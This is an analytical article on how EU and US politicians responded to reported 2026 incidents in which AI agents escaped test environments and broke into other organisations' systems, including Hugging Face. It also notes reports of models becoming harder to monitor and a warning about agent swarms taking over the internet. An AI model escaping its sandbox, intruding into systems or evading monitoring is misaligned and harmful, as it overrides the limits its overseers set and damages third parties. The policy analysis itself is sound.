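In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Politicians on both continents learned about the incidents at about the same time, so their responses are a good test of whether the two sides were reacting to the same events or one was following the other. A side that was following should have waited for the other's response, cited it or copied it.

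The Commission used existing law, under which the AI Office had gained enforcement powers on 2 August. By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

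American politicians had no federal frontier AI law to use. In September, the state sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face in a letter asking developers for a voluntary pact. In Congress, the June draft of the FRONTIER Act already included audits and incident reports, so its sponsors can't have taken them from anything the Commission did in the autumn.

In his own proposal on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and warned that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as its own risk staff, and to let them publish their findings. He also asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or to exempt them from antitrust law.

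Amodei did not mention Europe. Constantin finds this odd, because much of what Amodei described has been compulsory for the most advanced models in the EU since August 2025. The AI Act does require testing, risk reduction and incident reporting, but it does not require companies to slow down, coordinate with competitors or give evaluators a desk, which were the new parts of his proposal. He may have addressed Washington because only it could grant the exemption he wanted.

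The American and European responses therefore look like reactions to the same incidents. The American sponsors cited them, and the European Commission's questions were about them. Neither side seems to have needed the other's example, and the claim that one followed the other is unsupported.

Earlier legislative choices affected what each side could do next. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but in California a break-in that injured nobody may not count as a critical safety incident unless the model also dangerously deceived its developer. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, property damage would have been enough. The Commission's position is also somewhat uncertain, because some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the AI Act's reach, The Next Web reported in October.

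A formal investigation could still create a real link between the two debates. If the Commission fined an American developer, supporters of state laws would have their first example of enforcement to cite, and the Trump administration would have a new reason to threaten tariffs.

### Brussels after the midterms

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had helped them. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would improve its chances. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents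 such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and were likely to happen again.

This is the clearest case of an American political result affecting European plans, because von der Leyen spoke publicly of the opening in Congress. The effect on diplomatic tactics is documented, but she already had the goal, having joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for international control of frontier AI six weeks before the vote. The 2026 incidents would have given her a reason to keep pursuing it whoever had won.

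There is no evidence yet that the election has affected any law. The EU has not changed its frontier AI rules in response, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Trump can veto ordinary bills until his term ends in January 2029, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. European officials who want a binding agreement before then will still need his cooperation or many Republican votes.
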